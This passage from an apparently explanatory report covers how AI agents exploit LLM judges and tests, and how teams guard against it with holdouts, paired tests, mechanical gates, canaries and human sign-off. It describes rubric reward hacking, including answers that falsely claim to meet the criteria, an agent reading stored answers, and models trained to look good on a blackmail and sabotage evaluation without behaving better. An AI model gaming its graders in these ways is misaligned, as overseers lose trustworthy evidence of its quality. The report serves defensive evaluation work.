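The sums run over all criteria for 300 test questions. $N$ is 1 if the judge credits a criterion now and did not at the previous measurement, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent. The results for the medical runs were as follows:

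| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that matched the panel's before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score before training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.319 (step 350) |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

In science, the weak judge's rate rose from 63 to 75 percent, while the strong judge's stayed between 19 and 28 percent. Training models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical questions with the weak judge produced about the same increase as training the 7-billion-parameter model, so using a more capable agent did not avoid the problem.

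The starting rate of 39 percent probably reflects ordinary mistakes by a weak judge more than anything the model had learned. The rate could also rise simply because the model runs out of real improvements, so that mistakes make up most of the new credits. Either way, by late training most of what the weak judge newly rewarded was wrong by the panel's standard. The HealthBench scores, which come from other rubrics and another grader, support the same reading. They also show that the model trained with the weak judge still improved overall, gaining 0.079 in the first 200 steps and later losing about a fifth of that gain.

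Across all four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and had GPT-5.4 describe how each mistake happened. In about a third of the cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In another third, the judge gave credit for a statement that the answer seemed to imply but never made. In the rest, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

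A judge can give an answer full marks for content it doesn't contain. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on science questions with a Qwen judge. In the baseline method, the model first imitated answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, and then trained on the judge's scores. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of the model's answers for talking about their own correctness, structure or length. One answer to a physics problem claimed to present the required derivation, which it did not contain, and to be at least 7,000 words long. It also stated that "the response meets the rubric criteria," and the judge gave it full marks.

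Wang and colleagues then told the same judge to give no credit for such claims and had it regrade the flagged answers. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second model, which had started by matching a larger model's word choices as it wrote its own answers, hardly used the trick, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. One extra instruction exposed the cheating, but somebody had to know what to tell the judge.

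### How far to trust a panel of models

The exploitation rate depends on a panel of language models, which Mahmoud and colleagues checked against experts' pass-or-fail labels on 100 medical and 100 science prompts, with about 3,200 labels in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which is scored out of 100 and weights passes and fails equally. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, about as well as human graders agree with each other on similar tasks. GPT-OSS-120B did just as well. The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5, only four to six points below the panel that was correcting it.

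The experts had also labeled answers from older GPT-4 models. No person graded the answers that Qwen2.5-7B wrote after hundreds of training steps against a judge, where a panel is most likely to share the judge's blind spots. Each setting had only one training run, but the rise in the exploitation rate is believable because it recurred in both fields and at three model sizes. The 65 percent figure, however, measures disagreement among models, and it is unknown how many of those criteria a doctor would have rejected.

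The same experiment produced a warning sign that needs no second judge. The model writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt. A program then computes how probable the model finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

$$\Delta=\text{average of}\left(\ell^{\text{without}}-\ell^{\text{with}}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one). $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. With the weak judge, $\Delta$ improved until the middle of training and then stalled or got worse. In all four main runs its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end. This could tell a team when to stop at very little cost. It can't say what went wrong, and the only evidence for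 it so far is its agreement with the panel. A team also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many who only rewrite prompts don't have.

### What a better judge does not fix

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the original model, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel picked the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but picked the original model's on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

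The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and the number of false claims rose because the answers made more claims overall.

In the rubrics, criteria that rewarded an answer for including something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it might mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to any answer, rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent.

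However, the prompt for the rubric-free judges asked for a conciseness score and told them to rank a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. Some of the 78.4 percent may come from those instructions. No human readers took part, and a patient might want a shorter answer than a specialist would. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5 percent of their weight to avoiding things, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. That fits the explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it directly by retraining the model on more balanced rubrics.

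*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also largely from Scale AI, keeps the rubric but uses only part of it at each training step. For each question, it removes a random share of the criteria and scores all the model's answers on the rest. A model that opens every answer with a tidy list will satisfy the criterion "well-organized" whatever the question. If that criterion counts only half the time, the habit earns reward less reliably, and actually answering the question earns relatively more.

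In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3 models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token, graded their answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. On science questions, when no grading criteria were dropped during training, Sonnet's score for the largest model peaked at 67.5 percent near step 200 and fell to about 46 percent by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8 percent and fell to about 53 percent. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, dropping criteria raised scores by 7 points in science and 2 in medicine.

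Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, a team that used no dropout and stopped at the peak would have scored about 10 points higher than dropout's late average. But the team would have needed the expensive judge to find that peak, because the training judge's scores didn't show it. In medicine, dropping 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones also did worse than leaving the rubric alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model is learning to game those criteria.

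Nearly all of these results come from single runs. The only repeated dropout setting, in medicine on the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other. That difference is larger than the 2-point medical gain for the largest model, so that gain could be luck. A refinement that drops similarly worded criteria together beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons the study reports, but in the repeated case, the earlier pair of runs favored ordinary dropout. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to luck, though the grader there is still a model.

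### Training on cases like the test

An agent can also adapt to the cases in a test, even if the judge makes no mistakes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's safety training. One evaluation puts a model in invented situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these cases.

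The team generated many similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15 percent. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent. Although the problem had almost disappeared on the measure the team was tracking, misbehavior had not decreased in separate automated audits, which used situations unlike the training cases.

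Kutasov and colleagues got better results from another dataset, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the conversations look quite unlike the test. Training on 3 million tokens of it matched the improvement that had taken 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better in an automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

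The same pattern appears in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like cases. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the evaluation, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer. They think it is sensible for fixing a narrow fault, such as a single known way of tricking the model. In the shop, training on fifty conversations about late parcels would be reasonable if late parcels were the whole problem. If the test was meant to represent customer service in general, its results would now be poor evidence of how the model handles anything else.

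These experiments evaluated older Claude models using automated tests and audits from Anthropic, which makes the models. Even so, the audits showed what the original test no longer could, because the models hadn't been trained on cases like those in the audits.

### Judges built into products

An agent can adapt to a judge without any training. A developer can put the judge inside the agent, as some products already do when they return only drafts that a grader has approved. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, a short 2026 position paper by Dietz, calls the result a "co-adaptation spiral". Dietz works in information retrieval, which covers search engines and systems that write answers from the documents they find.

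A judge can become unreliable without anyone cheating. Researchers compare its ranking of existing systems with a human ranking, find close agreement and declare it reliable. Developers then use the judge inside their systems, for example to sort search results or filter training data, and the systems improve. But researchers validated the judge on systems that did not contain it, and it now grades systems that have already removed material it would score poorly. The scores come to reflect access to the judge as well as quality, and organizations may adopt worse systems as a result.

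*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a test by Clarke and Dietz of what happens when search systems are tuned to the judge that grades them. The judge was UMBRELA, an open-source version of the model that the search engine Bing uses to assess relevance. A program took systems from a 2024 research competition and reordered their search results by UMBRELA's own labels. Earlier research on conventional search systems had found a rank agreement of 0.89 between UMBRELA and people. The agreement was 0.63 for the altered systems and 0.38 among the top ten.

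These figures are Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.89 means that UMBRELA and people agreed on about 94 percent of pairs, 0.63 means about 82 percent and 0.38 means 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for random ordering. The best systems are harder for any judge to rank because they are close together, so the reordering may not fully explain the 0.38. That figure still matters most to someone choosing a product, because they will rarely be deciding between the best system and the worst.

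Human assessors also gave higher marks to several of the systems after UMBRELA had reordered their results, and Dietz insists that such gains are genuine. A judge can therefore be useful as part of a system and, for the same reason, be poorly suited to evaluating that system.

Dietz and colleagues took the idea further by building CRUCIBLE to find out how much a system can gain from knowing its judge. CRUCIBLE writes reports with citations from a collection of ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. For each of 19 report requests, human assessors had read the relevant documents and written 10 to 20 questions that a good report should answer, without help from a language model. The automated judge, a Llama model, checked how many of these questions a report answered and whether its citations supported its sentences.

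The team first gave CRUCIBLE the judge's prompts, so it could test each sentence in advance and discard those that would fail. Its citation score rose by about a fifth. Then they gave it the assessors' questions and answers, and the share of questions its reports answered rose by 44 to 59 percent. With both, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

The reports with near-perfect scores did contain the facts that the assessors had asked for. But the scores no longer measured whether the system could work out for itself what a reader needs to know, which it would have to do on a new request without an answer key. The experiment shows the extreme case, since developers don't normally have the whole key. But CRUCIBLE guessed some of the questions without help, such as how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff. When a language model drafts the key and people only edit it,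 another language model will probably guess more of it.

The study includes very little human judgment. The team compared two reports on the same topic, one from the ordinary CRUCIBLE and one from a version with inside knowledge. They could not agree on which had more relevant facts, although one member found the second version's citations more trustworthy. A 2025 competition provided better evidence. In a task with automated grading, checking citations in advance raised CRUCIBLE's citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the team's methods that did this scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a different task, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks aren't strictly comparable, but people still found differences between the team's methods, while automated grading gave nearly the same score to all those that checked citations in advance.

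Dietz gives four conditions under which an LLM judge's scores deserve trust:

1. **Independence.** The judge and the system it grades do not share a model family, prompts or training signals.
2. **Narrow questions.** A rubric splits the judgment into parts that a person can inspect, instead of asking for one overall impression.
3. **Answers that a language model can't guess.** The evaluation uses material from people, such as the assessors' questions.
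4. **Continuing human audit.** Each round of evaluation brings in new systems and new human judgments, because a judge's agreement with people expires as systems change.

The other experiments suggest limits to each of these safeguards. Independence is the hardest to keep because the evaluator doesn't control what developers put in their systems. In a closed loop it disappears at once, because the judge's verdicts are the training signal. Narrow questions make mistakes easier to find, but Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even on criteria as narrow as "no commas", and the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment made its mistakes on individual criteria. Unguessable answers protect the test only while they stay secret, and Dietz admits that people find them increasingly hard to write.

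Dietz argues that developers can defeat almost any automated safeguard, such as a panel of judges or a set of varied prompts, by building it into the system, but that they can't do the same with human judgment. This is true only of judgments people haven't made yet. Teams build in past judgments whenever they tune a judge or train a model on labeled examples, so a human audit that reuses last year's labels has the same weakness as any other fixed test. Dietz also doesn't compare an audited loop with an unaudited one, and the claim that whole fields are going through the spiral is a forecast based on a few experiments.

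A mechanical safeguard might do some of this. Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, where developers submit a working system to a platform and never see the judge's prompts or the answer key. Research competitions can do this because the organizers and the contestants are different people, but at the shop the same few engineers may write the agent, the rubric and the test cases.

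## Deciding what may flow back, and who may apply a change

A small team that writes its own agent, rubric and test cases can limit the information each test returns to the optimizer, even though it can't run a blind competition. It can also ensure that no single program or person proposes, approves and applies the same change.

### How much a test reveals

An optimizer might hear nothing about a test, or it might receive a critique of every reply. More detail makes improvement faster and wears the test out sooner. For a test of 100 conversations at the online shop, the options compare as follows:

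| What the optimizer receives | What it buys | What it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A measure that stays fair while the cases stay secret | Nothing, though developers may still know what the test covers |
| Pass or fail for the whole release | A barrier against shipping a bad version | At most 1 bit per release |
| One score | A way to compare versions and see a trend | At most 6.7 bits per version, since 101 scores are possible |
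| Failure categories written by a person | A direction for the next change, without the cases | 5 bits if the person only ticks which of five fixed categories had failures, and more if they write freely |
| A critique of every case | The fastest improvement | Up to 100 bits in the verdicts, plus whatever the critiques say about the right answers |

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show why the number of bits matters. Let $\beta$ be the chance that a test gives a misleading score to a version that somebody chose without seeing any results. An optimizer that has received $k$ bits could have arrived at any of $2^k$ versions, so the chance of a misleading score for the one it did arrive at is at most

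$$2^k\beta$$

On a test with 2,000 cases, the chance that a score is off by more than 5 points is below 0.01 percent. After ten pass-or-fail answers, that upper limit rises to about 9 percent. After ten exact scores, each containing up to 11 bits of information, it exceeds 100 percent and so no longer limits the chance of such an error.

This is a worst case, and few real optimizers exploit every bit they get, but the bit count is still a useful guide. A checklist of five categories leaks less than one exact score and is much more useful for deciding what to fix. Rounding the score to the nearest 5 points cuts the leak from 6.7 bits to 4.4, and the team loses almost no useful information because a score from 100 cases is uncertain by about 5 points anyway.

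Withholding all results does not make a test fully independent, because developers usually know what it measures. Dietz and colleagues built their report-writing system, CRUCIBLE, with one evaluation in mind and compared it with a similar system built for a different evaluation. CRUCIBLE scored 16 to 100 percent higher, depending on the measure, before it received any of the judge's prompts or answers. Some of that difference may be because CRUCIBLE is the better system.

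A team can use different levels for different sets of cases. In Wahi's loop, a language model reads the failing training cases in full and diagnoses them. The program records only the overall pass rate on the holdout, and nobody reads the individual holdout failures.

### Separate cases and a separate judge

Cases that supply critiques become training material, so the team needs other cases for measuring. Wahi's program runs the original agent once on the whole test set, splits the set so that both parts have the same share of passes and failures, and keeps that split for the entire run. If it drew a new split each round, cases that had already shaped the prompt would end up in the holdout.

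Many teams have too few cases to split. Wahi uses no holdout for sets of fewer than 20 cases, which include most of the ten sets in the report. Several others have a holdout of four to eight cases, which Wahi calls a smoke alarm, and a single case moves the result by 12 to 25 points.

Because new cases don't correct the judge's repeatable errors, the measuring judge should use a different model family and prompt, and the optimizer should not have access to its verdicts. Goel and colleagues used an outside model in this way, and its scores showed when to stop training. The extra cost is modest because the second judge only has to grade the holdout.

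### Why a holdout wears out

Suppose 50 versions of the shop's agent all handle 70 percent of conversations properly, and the team scores each one on 100 held-out cases. A single score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/100}$, or 4.6 points. The highest of 50 independent scores lies about 2.25 standard errors above the average, so the best version will appear to handle about 80 percent. Its lead of 10 points is pure luck. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

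| Equally good versions | Luck of the best, 100 cases | 400 cases | 1,600 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 points | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 10.3 points | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 13.9 points | 7.0 | 3.5 |

In practice, all the versions run on the same cases and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their errors are not independent. If the scores of each pair of versions have a correlation of 0.75, the best of 50 versions will score about 5 points too high on 100 cases.

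The table also assumes that all the versions existed before anyone saw a score. An optimizer that uses old scores to design new versions can inflate its results much further. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning competitions in which contestants submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores on a public leaderboard. On a test of 400 yes-or-no questions, a contestant who knows nothing could submit 100 sheets of random answers, keep the 50 or so that got at least half right, and answer each question by a majority vote of those sheets. The combined sheet would score about 61 percent, compared with 56 percent for the best single sheet. With 400 random sheets, the figures are 71 and 57 percent. On new questions, all of these sheets, including the combined ones, would score about 50 percent.

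A program that merges the lessons from every slightly better prompt does something similar, though nobody at the shop would do this deliberately. Dwork and colleagues showed the effect with an ordinary method of analysis. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout was over 63 percent, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50 percent on new data.

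### Making a holdout last

New labeled cases cost money, so the obvious remedy of replacing the holdout regularly is expensive. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, which puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst submits a version, and the program compares its scores on the training cases and the holdout. If they differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst can no longer use that holdout.

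At the shop, a version might score 85 on the training cases and 83 on the holdout. With a threshold of 4 points, which the program varies slightly at random, the team would see 85. If the holdout score were 74, the team would see something near 74 and use one unit of the budget. A team that rarely overfits can therefore check many versions against the holdout. In the coin-flip experiment, the method kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy, and when 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

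The mathematical guarantee needs far more data than a typical agent test has. For 100 questions, answers within 10 points, 95 percent confidence and a budget of one, the theorem's constants require about 1.4 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues say these values are not meant for direct use, and they set looser ones in their own experiment, which still had 10,000 held-out examples. A team with a few hundred conversations can use the same idea, but without the guarantee.

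A second method from the same paper, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a version falls short of a required score. It limits how often the rarer answer may occur. Fifty yes-or-no answers can form about $10^{15}$ different sequences, but only 1,276 if at most two of the answers are "yes". A release gate that nearly always gives the same answer therefore reveals very little each time.

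Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler to run. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. If the shop's best version has 80 points and the margin is 5, the Ladder reports 80 for a new version that scores 83. The developers can't tell whether the new version was slightly better or much worse, so they can't build on small fluctuations. In a variant that needs no tuning, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the two versions' scores on the same cases.

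With ordinary scoring, the error under attack can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ cases. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, so the number of submissions hardly matters. For 50 versions and 400 cases, this bound is still about 0.21, or 21 points, before constants, so it is also loose for small tests. In simulated attacks on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would produce. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, it gave nearly the same ranking as the organizers' own system. The contestants had hardly overfitted, so this result shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it helps.

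Both methods assume that somebody counts all the queries. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts using it. If five teams, or five AI agents working in parallel, share a holdout but keep separate records, they would need roughly five times as many cases. The shop should keep one log for each holdout, record every look in it, and decide in advance when to retire the holdout.

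Blum and Hardt also suggest why reused holdouts often stay more reliable than theory predicts. People who use the holdout only to check whether their latest version clearly beats the last one are already following the Ladder's rule.

### Testing each change before accepting it

Many loops make small edits one at a time and keep each edit that raises the score. *SAGE* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in this rule. A better average can hide cases that used to pass and now fail, and a small, noisy test lets through edits that were merely lucky. Suppose an edit to the shop's prompt fixes 12 of 100 conversations and breaks 8. The score rises by 4 points, but when 20 cases change, an edit with no real effect would do at least this well a quarter of the time. A paired test, which counts only the cases that changed, would not accept it. If the edit fixed 15 and broke 5, an edit with no real effect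 would do as well only 2 percent of the time. SAGE uses a test of this kind and also penalizes newly broken cases more heavily.

Repeated testing lets some useless edits through by chance, about one in twenty with a 5 percent test. *PACE* (2026) uses an "anytime-valid" test, whose error rate stays within its limit no matter when the team looks at the results or stops collecting them. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) spreads a fixed allowance for false acceptances over an unlimited series of edits, giving each new edit a smaller share, and rejects an edit when the evidence is unclear. Its individual statistical parts have proofs, but nobody has proved that the combination is safe when the agent itself proposes the edits.

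It is less clear that such tests produce better agents. In SAGE's experiments, on five benchmarks with four models, the paired test helped most where the ordinary rule broke the most cases. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) shows a run in which the ordinary rule's early gains disappeared in later rounds. But *TAME* (2026) reports that Hu and Tang found the statistical tests they tried did not beat the ordinary rule on final score over whole runs. A strict test also rejects real improvements, especially when there are few cases. The stronger reasons to use one are that the reported gains are more likely to be real and that the agent breaks fewer things customers already rely on.

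### Who may propose a change and who may apply it

A test can only protect the loop if the optimizer has no way around it. Wahi's system, PROCTOR, divides the work among four components, all of them language-model agents:

- The Critic reads failing training cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not write prompt text.
- The Optimizer drafts a small edit from the diagnosis, but cannot run tests or apply the edit.
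- The Teacher reviews the text of the edit and may reject it, but cannot rewrite it.
- The Orchestrator runs the tests, holds the files and applies edits that have passed every check.

No component both proposes and applies a change. The first three components have no tools and can't search the file system for an answer key. Software settings enforce these limits, so they don't depend on the models following instructions.

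Each edit first meets four mechanical checks. The program rejects it if it adds more than one example, if it contains more than two changes to the instructions (five when the Critic has called for restructuring), if it tells the agent to read files or run commands, or if the edited prompt no longer produces output in the required format. Only then does the Teacher review it. Let $M$ be 1 if the edit passes the mechanical checks and $T$ be 1 if the Teacher approves. The Orchestrator applies the edit only if

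$$M = T = 1$$

and, after running the training cases again, keeps it only if the pass rate has not fallen. The Teacher therefore can't rescue an edit that failed a mechanical check. Wahi's reason is that the Teacher is itself an LLM judge and that the edits it reads may be written to persuade it.

The order also makes sense given how much compute each step uses. In the one run with full usage records, the exchange between the Critic, the Optimizer and the Teacher used about 15,000 tokens, and running the tests used about 45 million. The mechanical checks use almost no compute.

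Another safeguard is a test case that no honest agent can pass, which Wahi calls a canary. The shop could add a conversation whose reference answer requires a code that appears nowhere in the conversation or the database. An agent that supplies the code must have seen the answer key, so a perfect score sets off an investigation. One canary per test set is enough, and it can expose leaks that nobody has thought of. An agent could defeat it by failing that case on purpose, though Wahi has not seen this happen. The canary also belongs in the holdout, because if the optimizer received critiques of it, it might write the code into the prompt.

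### What the gates caught

Over about 50 rounds on ten test sets, the gates recorded 13 rejections or reversions. Six involved edits that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent, and the Teacher had approved all six. Three edits added instructions for the agent to read files or run commands, and two added too many examples. The other two incidents involved the placeholder that replaced a rubric and an agent that passed an impossible case by reading stored answers.

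The six reversions are the best evidence in the record because they show that reading an edit wasn't enough to tell what it would do. The two rejections for extra examples are weaker evidence. The Optimizer may only have been following its instructions, which allowed three examples per round, while the mechanical check allowed one. The record also can't show how many bad edits got through, and Wahi leaves the comparison with an ordinary optimizer to a companion paper.

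On the set of 100 contract cases, scores rose 11.1 points in training and 10.5 points on the holdout, a similarity Wahi thinks is unlikely to be a coincidence. But at a pass rate of 70 percent, a single score on the 19 held-out cases has a standard error of about 10 points. None of the gates stopped anything in that run, so its success is not evidence for or against the gates.

The mechanical gates also depend on the judge. On the contract sets, an LLM judge produces the pass rate used to decide whether an edit survives. The rule stops edits that the judge scores poorly, but it would not stop one like the preamble of favored terms, which scored well without making the agent any better at finding defects.

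### Where a person has to sign

There is a reasonable case for leaving people out. Mechanical checks apply the same standard to every edit, while human reviewers get tired and can be talked into approving a change. Human approval can also become a formality. In a study by He and colleagues, reviewers at one company increasingly approved code without comment. Where an exact check covers everything that matters and a bad release is easy to undo, human approval may only add delay.

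Most agents are not in that position. Wahi lists three kinds of failure that have no mechanical answer, including judges that rank harms wrongly and judges that reject a correct explanation because of its wording. One contract clause contained both an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The agent reported the illegal term, but the judge failed the agent for not reporting the semicolon. In another case, the agent and the human reviewer objected to the same clause for different but valid reasons, and the judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. For a third problem, the judges' leniency toward tidy but dangerous work, Wahi has only a partial remedy and has not measured how well it works. In all these cases, the code around the judge works correctly, but the judge is wrong about what matters.

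Some edits also look the same whether they are right or wrong. Suppose the optimizer adds a rule that refunds above 100 need a supervisor. The rule belongs in the prompt if it is the shop's policy, but if the optimizer inferred it from three failed test cases, it has memorized the test. Wahi asks whether the rule would still be correct if every test case were replaced. PROCTOR leaves that question to the Teacher, but someone who knows the shop's policy can answer it in seconds.

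A person should therefore sign at three points:

1. **Release to users.** Whoever signs sees the complete change to the prompt or model, the holdout result and some actual conversations. Until then, a bad edit has cost only computing time.
2. **Changes to reference labels.** All later scores depend on the labels, so no score can reveal that one is wrong. The faulty label that led Wahi's optimizer to delete correct tax rules passed through the loop as valid data. The optimizer may flag a label it disagrees with, but it may not change it.
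3. **Changes to the rubric.** An optimizer that can edit the rubric can raise the score without touching the agent. The rubric should stay fixed during a run, and the person who approves a new one should not be the person whose results depend on the score.

When labels or criteria change, the team should rescore the old agent under the new ones. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of the next gain came from the agent.

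None of this takes much time. Wahi's 50 rounds amounted to about ten runs, so a person who signed only finished prompts would have signed about ten times over several months. Reading all 50 edits, at five minutes each, would have taken about four hours. The mechanical checks still do most of the filtering, which leaves few enough prompts to sign that the person signing can read each one.

### The EU's rule on feedback loops

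According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they reach the market or enter service. Developers must design these systems to prevent or minimize the feeding of biased outputs into later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, took effect on July 27 and postponed it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI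 has been published* names employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the listed fields. The rule would probably cover a hiring agent but not the shop's refund agent.

The article does not mention LLM judges, holdouts or human approval, and it is unclear from its wording whether rewriting a prompt counts as continuing to learn. Technical standards could settle such questions, but by October 2026 only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. For AI built into products, the Commission may limit the requirement where product law already gives equal protection.

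Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* gives companies a related reason to fix the limits of a loop in advance. It requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider that wants its agent to keep improving without a new assessment therefore has to decide, before the first one, what the optimizer may change.

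## Designing human review that adds independent evidence

A person who signs off a release, a label or a rubric protects the loop only if they know something beyond the judge's verdict. Suppose a reviewer at the online shop opens a conversation, sees that the judge gave it full marks for policy, and agrees. The shop now has a human approval on file, but if the judge misread the policy, the reviewer may well have missed the mistake too, because the verdict gave them no reason to look for one.

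What a review adds depends mostly on what the reviewer sees first and what they have to produce:

| What the reviewer does | What this can catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms or corrects the judge's verdict | Blatant errors, quickly | The verdict sways the reviewer, so plausible errors survive with a human approval attached |
| Labels the output without seeing the verdict | Errors the judge makes again and again | Reviewers differ, and a bare score doesn't explain why |
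| Writes the facts a good answer must contain, which a model then looks for | Missing or wrong content in any number of outputs | Nobody checks for a fact that nobody wrote down, and the model can see a match where there is none |
| Reads whole transcripts with no rubric | Faults that nobody expected, including faults in the test | It is slow and uneven, and it produces no number |
| Compares two outputs side by side | Small differences in quality | The better output may still be bad |
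| Settles disputes between other graders | Hard cases and unclear rules | Errors on which the graders agreed never come up |

### When the reviewer sees the verdict first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects people who supervise an AI system. They asked 150 people in Spain to rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low in three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed toward guilt or all toward innocence. A made-up AI system also estimated the probability of guilt, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's estimate first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other half gave their judgment before seeing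 the estimate.

In the third case, 66.2 percent of the people who judged first got it right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had already seen the wrong estimate. A second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence, found a smaller effect in the same direction. When the evidence pointed to innocence, people who had seen the wrong estimate put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 among people who had not seen it.

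In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 participants (16.7 percent) settled on the system's wrong answer when they had to confirm or change it. Another 67 chose "medium", so far more participants hesitated than accepted the wrong answer. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay from Dietz's group at the University of New Hampshire, overstates this result by citing the experiment as evidence that reviewers usually agree blindly with a judge.

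When people who had judged first saw the wrong estimate and could revise their answer, their accuracy fell from 66.2 to 43.2 percent, which was not reliably better than the other group's 34.2 percent. A team should therefore store the reviewer's first label and keep the reviewer from changing it after seeing the judge's verdict. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a third party settle any conflict between the label and the verdict.

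Showing reviewers the judge's verdict first may help when the verdict is correct. In the first experiment, 63.2 percent of people who saw a correct estimate before judging got both of the other two cases right, compared with 35.1 percent of those who judged first. That advantage disappeared in the second experiment, but if a judge is nearly always right, showing its verdicts might still raise the average quality of the labels. However, the labels would get worse in the cases where the judge is wrong, which are the cases that a review of the judge is supposed to find.

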